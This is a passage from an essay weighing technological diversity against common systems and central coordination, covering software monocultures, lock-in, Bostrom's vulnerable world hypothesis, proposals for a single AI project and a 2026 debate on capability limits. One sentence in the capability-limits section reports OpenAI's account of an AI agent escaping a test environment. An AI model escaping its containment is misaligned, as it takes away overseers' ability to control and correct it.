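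These experiments show that supplier diversity is different from design diversity. Using different students, universities, AI companies and programming languages did not guarantee different errors. Knight and Leveson therefore thought that software engineers might have to look for likely common failures and deliberately design against them, as hardware engineers do. For example, someone could tell one team to solve the circle problem by geometry and another to search for the smallest circle that fits.

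N-version programming also does not increase diversity of purpose, because all the programs have to do the same thing so that their outputs can be compared. It would fit easily into Ellul's technical system, where engineers judge every design by its effectiveness.

### Windows and the worms

When nearly everyone uses the same product, its flaws expose the whole society to the same failures. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made this argument about Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on 94% to 97% of personal computers by the estimates they cite. The seven security experts compared this to a farm with a single crop. They were mainly concerned about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread fast because they did not have to work on many different kinds of computer.

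Geer and colleagues distinguish replication from diversification. A second, identical database server protects a company against a random hardware fault, but not against a worm that can infect both servers. The company needs a different kind of server to protect against the worm.

Diversity can also protect people who keep using the vulnerable software. Suppose a worm would spread from each infected computer to three others if every computer ran that software. If only half of them run it, each infected computer infects 1.5 others on average, so the worm still spreads, but more slowly. If 30% run it, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out.

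This arithmetic suggests that Geer and colleagues were too optimistic about one of their proposals. They wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than half of the computers in a critical industry, and thought this would remove the risk of monoculture. The limit would have reduced the damage, but a fast enough worm could still have infected half of the industry's computers. An attacker could also combine several weaknesses, as Nimda's author did with five.

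The paper is right about supplier diversity. Geer and colleagues opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company because this would leave two monopolies and just as many identical computers. They wanted Microsoft to publish its interface specifications and offer Office on rival systems, so customers could leave Windows without losing their documents. They are less persuasive when they estimate, from the amount of code alone, that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. That estimate is about quality, and even an excellent operating system would be a monoculture if everybody used it.

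The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had already warned about Microsoft during the US antitrust case, published the paper but said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @Stake after the paper appeared, according to an eWeek article three years later.

### The CrowdStrike failure

The clearest later example was a faulty update, not an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update for its Falcon software to millions of Windows computers at the same time. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the software expected 20 fields of input and the update supplied 21. The software tried to read memory outside the permitted area and crashed the computer. Technicians often had to repair each machine by hand, because a computer that keeps crashing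 cannot download a correction.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix (2024) put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that CrowdStrike had only about 15% of the market for security software but 298 of the Fortune 500 as customers. A market can therefore look balanced overall while many of the organisations that matter most in an emergency rely on the same supplier.

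Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) were already monitoring hospital networks for ransomware attacks when the CrowdStrike outage happened. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, all of which used Epic's patient record software. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days. Tully and colleagues could see only that a service had stopped answering over the internet, so they could not tell whether staff had found a way around the problem or whether it harmed any patients.

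Design diversity limited the damage. Software and IT companies were among the least disrupted, and Axios attributes this to their use of Linux, which the faulty update did not affect. Many other businesses depend on these companies' services, so they were spared further disruption as well.

But there are cheaper protections against such a failure than a second design. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to one group of computers at a time, checks each group before continuing, and lets customers decide when to install them. With this procedure, the same bug might have crashed a few thousand computers before someone stopped the update. Customers would all still use the same product, but would run different versions of it during the rollout.

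### How one technology wins

Markets often end up with one design, even if keeping several would be safer. The economist Brian Arthur attributed this to increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Its makers learn from experience, people discover its faults, and more of them know how to use and repair it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where people have just got their first cars and may drive on either side of the road. Once slightly more people happen to drive on the left, everyone else has a good reason to do the same.

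In the simplest version of his model, everyone has the same preferences. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each new user, while technology B starts at 8 but would gain 3. The first person chooses A, which makes it worth 11 to the second, who also chooses it. B stays at 8 because nobody has tried it. The eleventh user gets 20 from A, but would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen that instead. Yet each of them chose the better technology available at the time. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 for the first user would have been enough to make everyone choose B, but by the eleventh user it would take more than 12.

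Arthur then adds a second type of user. Half the users prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At first they all choose their favourite, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that its extra improvements outweigh the other group's preference. From then on everybody chooses the leader, so its lead keeps growing and the market is locked in.

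*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses the gambler's ruin formula to calculate each technology's chance of winning the market. If a lead of ten users is enough to win over the other group, the market locks in after a hundred choices on average, and each technology starts with a 50% chance. But if the first three people happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 65%. A delayed train or a chance conversation could therefore affect which technology the whole market ends up using, and even somebody who knew everyone's preferences could not predict the winner.

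Some technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first. Later customers then have a reason to choose something else, so several technologies survive side by side. Whether a market converges on one technology in Arthur's model therefore depends on how returns change as adoption grows.

Arthur's paper took six years and 14 rewrites to reach an academic journal, according to IIASA, the research institute where he wrote it. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that lock-in can become more likely if people try to guess what others will choose. The model leaves out some forces that work against lock-in. Nobody owns the technologies in it, so no company can sell B cheaply to its first users and hope to profit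 later. Its users also choose once and never switch.

Cowan (1990) applies the theory to nuclear power. Most reactors use ordinary "light" water for cooling, although Cowan reports that this design is considered inferior to others. The US Navy had chosen the design early for submarines and invested heavily in it. By the time electricity companies wanted reactors, light water had a long lead, and was firmly established before the alternatives were ready.

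### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, though it may not be a good one. The economic historian Paul David described it in his 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. On early typewriters, the metal arms that carried the letters jammed if the typist hit certain keys in quick succession, and the QWERTY layout helped to prevent this. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it, so it survived after the jamming problem had gone. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a keyboard that put the most common letters under the resting fingers. David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed recovered the cost of retraining the typists within ten days.

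Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The Navy experiments lacked proper controls, and Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a more careful government study in 1956, typists who had retrained on his keyboard did no better than QWERTY typists who got a similar amount of extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also noted that QWERTY had competed with many other keyboards in its early years. If another layout had paid for itself in ten days, employers would have had an obvious reason to adopt it.

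Liebowitz and Margolis have the better argument about keyboards. Nobody has shown that Dvorak's layout is much faster, so QWERTY is weak evidence that markets choose badly. IIASA still presents QWERTY as an inefficient design that won.

The wider dispute is partly about what "lock-in" means. A critique of the idea, hosted by FindLaw, uses the term only for cases in which people are stuck with something inferior even though they know of a better alternative and switching would cost little. Such cases must be rare, because people usually do switch under those conditions. If lock-in only means that a technology stays dominant because switching costs too much, QWERTY qualifies, even if it is as good as any other keyboard.

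The case for keeping several designs needs only the weaker claim that a market can settle on one design before anyone has compared the options properly. After that, people stop learning about the alternatives, as they do about technology B in Arthur's model. One disadvantage of settling early is that nobody can say how good steam cars would be today after another century of development.

### Why markets neglect alternatives

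The chance to profit from an alternative that people will need later should partly correct the problem, but Daron Acemoglu argued in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) that this incentive is too weak. Inventors can improve a product that people want now or work on an alternative that will become useful only in the future. If they choose the alternative, other inventors are likely to improve on it before then and take the profits. Society still benefits, because the later work builds on the earlier, but the first inventor gets little or nothing.

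Suppose an alternative will be worth $100 million in ten years, and each year there is a 20% chance that a competitor replaces it with something better. The first inventor has only about an 11% chance of still being ahead by then, so the work is worth about $11 million to the inventor on average. If it costs $30 million, no investor who cares only about profit will pay for it, even though it may be worth more than that to society.

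Acemoglu's partial remedy is a diversity of researchers, because people with unusual interests, skills or beliefs may work on an alternative even when it does not maximise their profits. On this view, people who want their own technology for cultural reasons could develop things that are useful to others who do not share those reasons. For instance, Te Hiku's engineers developed ways of handling mixed-language recordings that other communities could try.

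The argument shows that markets can support too few alternatives, but it doesn't show which ones deserve more money. Governments and foundations can waste a great deal on designs that never become useful. The argument also applies less to an inventor who has a strong patent and can charge those who build on it. It is a better case for small early investments in several approaches than for large subsidies to any one of them. This fits Arthur's result that tipping a market is cheapest at the beginning.

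### What diversity costs

Stirling warns that diversity usually has drawbacks. A company that deliberately diversifies has to use some options it considers worse, and may lose economies of scale. His framework makes this trade-off explicit by adding the value of diversity, multiplied by a weight, to the average performance of the options. Suppose one design scores 10, another scores 8, and their disparity is 0.9. With a weight of 0, the company should use only the better design. With a weight of 10, it should use the better design for about 61% of the work and the worse one for 39%, which lowers average performance from 10 to about 9.2. The company has to choose the weight itself, based on how much it fears being wrong about its favourite design.

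Duplication is the most obvious cost. Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, as The Shape of Code notes, and somebody has to maintain them all for years. AI has made writing the versions much cheaper, and Ron and colleagues produced theirs without recruiting any programmers. But cheap versions are worth little if they contain the same mistakes, and people still have to pay for checking them, training staff and deciding what to do when the versions disagree.

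A second design also gives defenders more code to protect. Suppose two systems each have an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that both have one is only 1%, but the chance that at least one does is 19%. The case for diversity is much stronger for keeping services running than for keeping data secret. A hospital that can treat patients as long as either system works is much safer with two. If both systems hold the same patient records, however, a thief needs to break into only one, so the second system nearly doubles the risk of a leak.

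The third drawback is lost compatibility. Two designs may not be able to exchange files or spare parts, and staff who know one may be slow or make mistakes with the other. Geer and colleagues wanted to reduce this problem by combining different operating systems with common, published standards for exchanging data. This seems the right approach, although a flaw in a shared standard could affect all the designs. Common standards are useful enough that anyone proposing a separate design should be able to say which failure it would survive.

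Because of these costs, few organisations should duplicate everything. Knight and Leveson expected engineers to pick out the most critical functions and build alternatives only for those. A hospital could run most of its computers on one system and a few on another, and keep recent copies of patients' medication lists and allergies on those few. This would give thieves another place to steal the records from, but doctors could still look up a patient's allergies if all the other computers crashed.

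## The case for common systems and central coordination

Until the 1950s, shipping companies had no common container design, and this cost them heavily. Cargo came in many shapes, so dockworkers loaded most of it by hand, one sack or crate at a time. In April 1956 the American haulier Malcom McLean sent 58 truck bodies from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. According to the economist Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container, loading loose cargo cost about $5.83 a ton that year, while loading McLean's boxes cost about 16 cents a ton.

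The savings could not spread far while each shipping line used its own size of container. McLean's were 35 feet long and those of Matson, a Pacific line, were 24 feet, so neither company's equipment suited the other's containers. During the 1960s, international committees agreed on a few standard lengths, mainly 20 and 40 feet, and on a corner fitting that any crane could grip. A factory could then send a container by lorry, train and ship, regardless of who owned them.

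A common standard also makes it easier to connect computer networks. Suppose 20 networks each use their own format. Connecting every pair directly takes 190 translators, but if they agree on a common format, each network needs only one, or 20 in all. A newcomer would have to build 20 translators without the common format, but only one with it. Standards can therefore help small latecomers even more than established companies, which could afford the translators.

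Shared standards can also support very different systems. The shipping container standard specifies the outside of the box, and the sender decides what goes inside. The internet's basic protocol specifies how computers address and format small packets of data. Those packets can travel by copper, glass fibre or radio, and can carry a Māori song as easily as an advertisement. The case for standards is therefore a case for common connections, not for everybody wanting the same things.

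But standards do change what people build around them. Container ships need deep water and large yards, so London's old docks closed while Felixstowe, on the coast, grew. An open standard also does not stop companies from relying on the same supplier. The services that failed together in the Amazon outage of October 2025 all used open internet protocols, but they rented their computers from Amazon.

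### Sharing the cost of large models

Common systems also spread fixed costs over many users. Suppose a base model costs $500 million to train, and adapting it to one language costs $100,000. A people with 50,000 speakers would spend $10,000 per speaker to train its own base model, but only $2 per speaker to adapt an existing one.

Small languages also benefit from what a model learns from large ones. A speech recogniser trained on hundreds of languages has already learned to separate speech from noise and to recognise sounds that many languages share, so it needs recordings of a small language only to learn how that language differs. This helps explain why the general model Omnilingual did so much better on Luo than the specialised model that Singh and colleagues trained. Choosing the specialised model for the sake of diversity would have given Luo speakers worse speech recognition.

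Even the specialised model that did best on Hausa was adapted from a general one, so in practice developers often choose between using a common base model as it is and adapting it. Either way, the base model's owner decides which languages to improve support for next.

### One planet and one set of instruments

Benjamin Bratton, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks that some problems need computation on a planetary scale. In *Planetary Sapience*, he imagines the Blue Marble photograph of the Earth as a film of the planet's 4.5 billion years in fast-forward. Very recently, he writes, Earth has evolved a "smart exoskeleton" of sensors and computers that can calculate how old the planet is and whether it is getting warmer. Antikythera, the research programme he directs, describes the scientific idea of climate change as an achievement of this system.

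Finding out whether the planet is warming, and why, requires countries to measure in compatible ways and share their results. Suppose a weather station moves from a city roof to a cooler airfield, and its readings drop by half a degree. Someone with only that station's records might mistake the drop for a change in the climate. Scientists compare the readings with those of neighbouring stations and correct the jump. They combine thousands of corrected records with measurements from ships, buoys and satellites, and weight them so that Europe's many stations do not outweigh the sparse measurements from the Pacific. To find the cause of the warming, they run models of the atmosphere and oceans with and without the greenhouse gases that people have added, and compare the results with the measurements.

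Bratton slightly overstates the role of computers. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand in 1896 an estimate of how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and the engineer Guy Callendar detected the warming in 1938, using records from about 150 weather stations. But Callendar relied on measurements from many countries, which supports the more important part of Bratton's argument.

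Bratton's picture resembles Teilhard's noosphere, which Hui wants to fragment, but Bratton doesn't expect it to produce universal love. He is also impatient with the wish to return to nature. In Noema's *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, he says people must "reclaim the artificial", and that the response to climate change must be as human-made as its cause. The White Review's *Climate Science as Sensory Infrastructure* is harsher about critics who, like Heidegger's followers, blame Western metaphysics. It argues that reactionaries and fascists now carry on the old humanist disdain for science most vigorously. This is a fair warning to admirers of technodiversity, but Hui does not reject science, and someone can trust the temperature record and still disagree about what to do.

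People can share a network of sensors without sharing a purpose. A fishing village and an insurance company can use the same storm forecast to make quite different decisions. Bratton calls the use of planetary-scale computation to predict consumer behaviour "one of the world-historical misuses of a technology" (HOLO, *Benjamin Bratton on the Misuse of Planetary-Scale Computation*), which implies that it could serve a different purpose.

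A shared network can also produce more than one picture of the planet. The sociologist Jennifer Gabrys argues in *The internet of things and the rise of planetary computerization* (University of Minnesota Press, 2016) that sensors and datasets "multiply rather than consolidate versions of the planet". In climate science, for example, several groups calculate the global temperature separately, using different methods on overlapping data. When they agree, their result is more reliable than any one group's, although a fault in the stations they share could skew all their results.

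Gabrys, in *Becoming Planetary*, accepts that planetary computation makes climate change visible. She objects that viewing the whole Earth from a distance makes it look like something to manage, and she connects this with colonial control. Her objection is weak against a thermometer network but stronger against the deliberate, planet-wide terraforming that Bratton wants to do next. One town can build a sea wall while another restores a marsh. But if a government sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, it would affect every country, and none could choose its own temperature. Such a decision needs coordination, so it matters who makes it.

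### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the risk of a catastrophic invention as a reason for central control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

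Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate. It also has many actors with varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

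Bostrom describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** A destructive technology becomes so easy to use that a few malicious people are enough. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors gain an incentive to cause mass destruction. If each of two states could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, fear alone might make one of them attack.
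- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** Very many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, everyday driving and heating could add up to devastation.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who have cooperated perfectly well go ahead because they have misjudged it. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists expected an explosion of six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

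Bostrom considers four general remedies. He thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would not help enough against weapons that are easy to make. Suppose a million people would misuse such a weapon, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would reduce the chance of devastation only from 100% to about 95%.

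That leaves very effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers look for suspicious activity and officers investigate it. Global governance could forbid a first strike or make every country cut its emissions. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version of the argument by Bostrom and van der Merwe, defines effective global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity, a "singleton". This could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states. The paper also argues against waiting for the danger to appear, because such institutions take years to build, while a blogger might explain a deadly new technique two days after scientists publish it.

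Bostrom's argument is a serious challenge to technodiversity because he lists the variety of people's motives among the sources of danger. Encouraging people to develop technology for their own purposes may also encourage the few whose purpose is mass murder.

### How much central control the hypothesis supports

A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, although Bostrom does not say that it is. If every invention had a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, a thousand inventions would include at least one about 63% of the time. But if protective inventions halved the danger after each draw, the total risk would stay below 0.2%, however many balls people drew. Nobody knows which example is closer to reality, and Bostrom's principle of developing protective technologies first is meant to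 bring about the safer one.

The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much policing or global governance. Nielsen believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium grains under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, but once they understood the chemistry, any of them could start one that burned across the planet.

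Nielsen still wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, so he asks how to give people and markets a reason to develop protective technology. Among other measures, he suggests taxing AI companies for the dangers they create. A tax would work better against many small harms than against a fanatic, whom it would not deter. Bostrom's case for prevention is hard to rebut for dangers of that kind.

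But the hypothesis supports only a narrow kind of central control. Bostrom says the police would need to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and global institutions would need to solve problems where failure means devastation, but they would not have to make states cooperate on much else. A world authority could adopt one of Bostrom's milder proposals, restricting machines that make DNA to a few closely watched laboratories, and still let every region choose its own farming, housing and social networks.

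Central control also does little about hidden risks, since a Type 0 disaster by definition happens even when everybody coordinates. Independent teams that use different methods would be more likely to find a mistake like the one about lithium. They would still need a rule that lets one worried team delay the experiment, because otherwise the most optimistic team could go first.

### A single AI project

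Several people have applied the argument from danger to AI by proposing that one organisation should build the most advanced systems. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits, and governments would enforce the ban on other developers. A single international project would not have to rush to beat a rival, and it could keep dangerous models in a few well-guarded places.

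Others want a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission wanted the programme to win a race, and it would centralise AI development within the United States but not worldwide. The plan therefore lacks the main safety advantage of an international monopoly, although one national project might still guard its models better than several companies could.

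History suggests that an international monopoly on AI would be difficult to establish. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. A state that is behind in AI might similarly suspect that a monopoly would make its disadvantage permanent.

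Supporters often mention CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954 to share the cost of equipment none of them could easily afford alone. CERN is a good model for sharing costs but a poor one for a monopoly, since it has no power to stop anyone else from doing physics. It also shows that a central project can keep more than one design. Its largest accelerator feeds two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which separate teams built to different designs. Both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012, so neither had to rely on its own instrument alone. An international AI project could likewise have two teams build models on different principles and test each other's work, though one authority would still decide what both models were for.

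### The 2026 exchange on capability limits

AI companies have recently discussed a more modest kind of coordination, in which several developers remain but accept common limits. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

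His rivals at OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI also says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", so it is proposing common rules rather than a single project.

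A common limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity. At each point in a text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If it typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

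Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, although he says this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. A safeguard that takes a year to develop now has to cope with a much larger change in the models than before.

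Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only the base model, not the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two problems that Anthropic sees with such a limit: developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

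Lorica also gives a good example of why loss is an incomplete measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. Kaplan's criticism therefore seems right, but it is an argument against relying only on loss rather than against having limits. Pachocki had himself suggested combining loss with other measurements.

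A perplexity limit could also affect the diversity of designs. OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, so another company's score on different text would not be comparable. Regulators would need a common test that each company had kept out of its training data. Even then, the test would suit models that predict text, and an AI built on another principle might have no perplexity score. A careless rule could leave such a system unregulated, or forbid it because nobody knew how to measure it.

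Limits are easier to agree on when there are few developers. Suppose each developer has a 98% chance of keeping to an agreement for a year, independently of the others. Five developers would all keep to it about 90% of the time, but a hundred would do so only about 13% of the time. With fewer developers, inspectors would also have fewer data centres to visit. These advantages of concentration last only while outsiders cannot build comparable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, already writes of a "sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI, and emphasises how much depends on the safeguards each chooses.

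The agreement also lacks most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The educational technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since by OpenAI's own account an agent's escape from a test environment led the company to stop training and testing its strongest models in September, even though the pause hurt its competitive position. But the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI can choose to end it.

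### When the central authority fails

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. A limit that leading companies design could protect their lead as well as the public. Altman and Brockman have accepted in principle that they should not decide alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they and Ilya Sutskever wrote in an earlier statement that they wanted the public to set the limits and goals of superintelligent systems democratically, with users having "a lot of control" within those limits. If the limits are broad, this would let people use the systems for different purposes under common rules.

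Handing control to a government would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but somebody could then use the central system to seize power. Bostrom acknowledges this danger more openly than many of his critics suggest, and warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad ideology or a special interest captured it, that government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Ellul's remark that unity makes a system fragile applies to political institutions as well as to factories.

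Bostrom and van der Merwe suggest reducing this risk by dividing control of a surveillance system among several independent bodies, all of which would have to consent to its use. Suppose there are three bodies, each with a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands. If those chances are independent, all three would fall into the wrong hands only about once in 8,000 cases. But if each body also has a 5% chance of failing to respond in an emergency, the system would fail to act in about 14% of emergencies. And if one president appoints the heads of all three bodies, their failures will not be independent.

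## Whether technologies converge by necessity or by choice

Central coordination would remove little variety if technologies were going to become alike anyway. Hui builds on the anthropologist Leroi-Gourhan's distinction between technical tendencies and technical facts. A technical tendency is whatever comes out the same wherever people make things. Hui's example in *Machine and Sovereignty* is the wheel, which is round in every civilisation that has one. A technical fact is the particular object people make when the tendency meets local conditions. The Inuit use different knives for whales and caribou, and Japanese knives differ from both. Custom also shapes these objects. The handle of a Lappish spoon reflects religious tradition, and the bowl of a Japanese one recalls the shell that people once tied to a stick.

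Physics explains why anyone who wants to roll a load over firm ground needs round wheels, but it doesn't explain why some people use wheels this way and others don't. Before Europeans arrived, people in Mexico put round wheels on small figurines but didn't build carts, since they had no large animals to pull them. So whether technologies must converge depends on what people want and what they have to work with.

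Hui argues that modernisation has let the general tendency overwhelm local differences, but this describes convergence without explaining it. The organisers of Hui's Berlin symposium asked whether centralisation in AI is "a technical imperative, or a strategy for concentrating power" (ICI Berlin). People may also copy a design because it is cheap or compatible with what others use, or because they fear a rival who has it. If people reached the same design separately, the problem itself probably led them there. If they copied it, it may still be the best design, but the similarity alone is weak evidence of that.

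### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

The diversity of Soviet computer designs caused engineers trouble in the mid-1960s. Twenty-six institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their parts without common standards, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Even the byte, the group of bits that usually stores one character, had six bits in the BESM-6 and seven in the Minsk-32.

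In 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet plan for 1966 called for a similar family, with the fastest machine a hundred times as fast as the slowest. On 27 January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting IBM's architecture, the instructions and data formats on which programs rely. Soviet computers could then run software that IBM and its customers had already written.

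IBM's design had technical advantages. An eight-bit byte can represent 256 characters, compared with 64 for a six-bit byte. Soviet researchers also found that IBM's programs used a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on Soviet machines. But the main attraction was software. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write an operating system and the other basic programs. Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that Soviet software was roughly where American software had been in 1960.

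Other reasons had little to do with engineering. Ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. Officials had hoped to work with French companies, but the companies produced no workable plan. Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens offered licences at lower prices than IBM's, but the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time.

Levin was also impressed that large companies in several countries had settled on nearly the same kind of computer family. This would be good evidence of a technical tendency if they had done so independently, but all of Levin's examples go back to one design. ICL and Siemens were building machines under licence from the American company RCA, which had modelled its own on IBM's.

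In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who was in charge of the project's software, proposed switching to the design that ICL and Siemens used. His opponents cited the documents already prepared, the agreements already made with other socialist countries, and IBM's better software. The minister kept the IBM design, and Rameev left the project. The work already done had become a reason to continue, much as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

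Historians disagree about whether there was a real alternative. In the museum's historical review, a later chief designer of the series writes that nobody proposed one when the commission made its recommendation. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude from declassified documents that leading scientists did propose other options and that the authorities ignored them, partly because each department looked after its own interests. The documents probably deserve more weight, since the museum's two writers both helped carry out the decision they describe.

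Money mattered as well. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) quotes the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin as saying in 1966 that buying patent rights abroad would save hundreds of millions of roubles in research. It also quotes Mikhail Sulim, a senior official on the project, who later said that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". Cappiello takes this as regret for abandoning Soviet designs, but Sulim had supported Rameev's proposal, so he may instead have regretted copying the wrong foreign computer.

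Once Soviet planners wanted programs to work everywhere, they almost had to adopt a common architecture, but it did not have to be IBM's. Soviet designs also survived, and the BESM-6 stayed in production for 19 years. Factories sold 355 of these machines, while the socialist countries built more than 15,000 computers in the IBM-compatible series.

### The same architecture in America and China

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step weighs earlier pieces of the text by their relevance to the current one, and a second step processes the result. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar the American Llama 4 and the Chinese DeepSeek V3 still are in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and asks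 whether developers are "simply polishing the same architectural foundations".

The leading open-weight models are even more alike. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major one at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a "mixture of experts", a transformer in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about the designs of their best models, so it is less certain that those models share this design.

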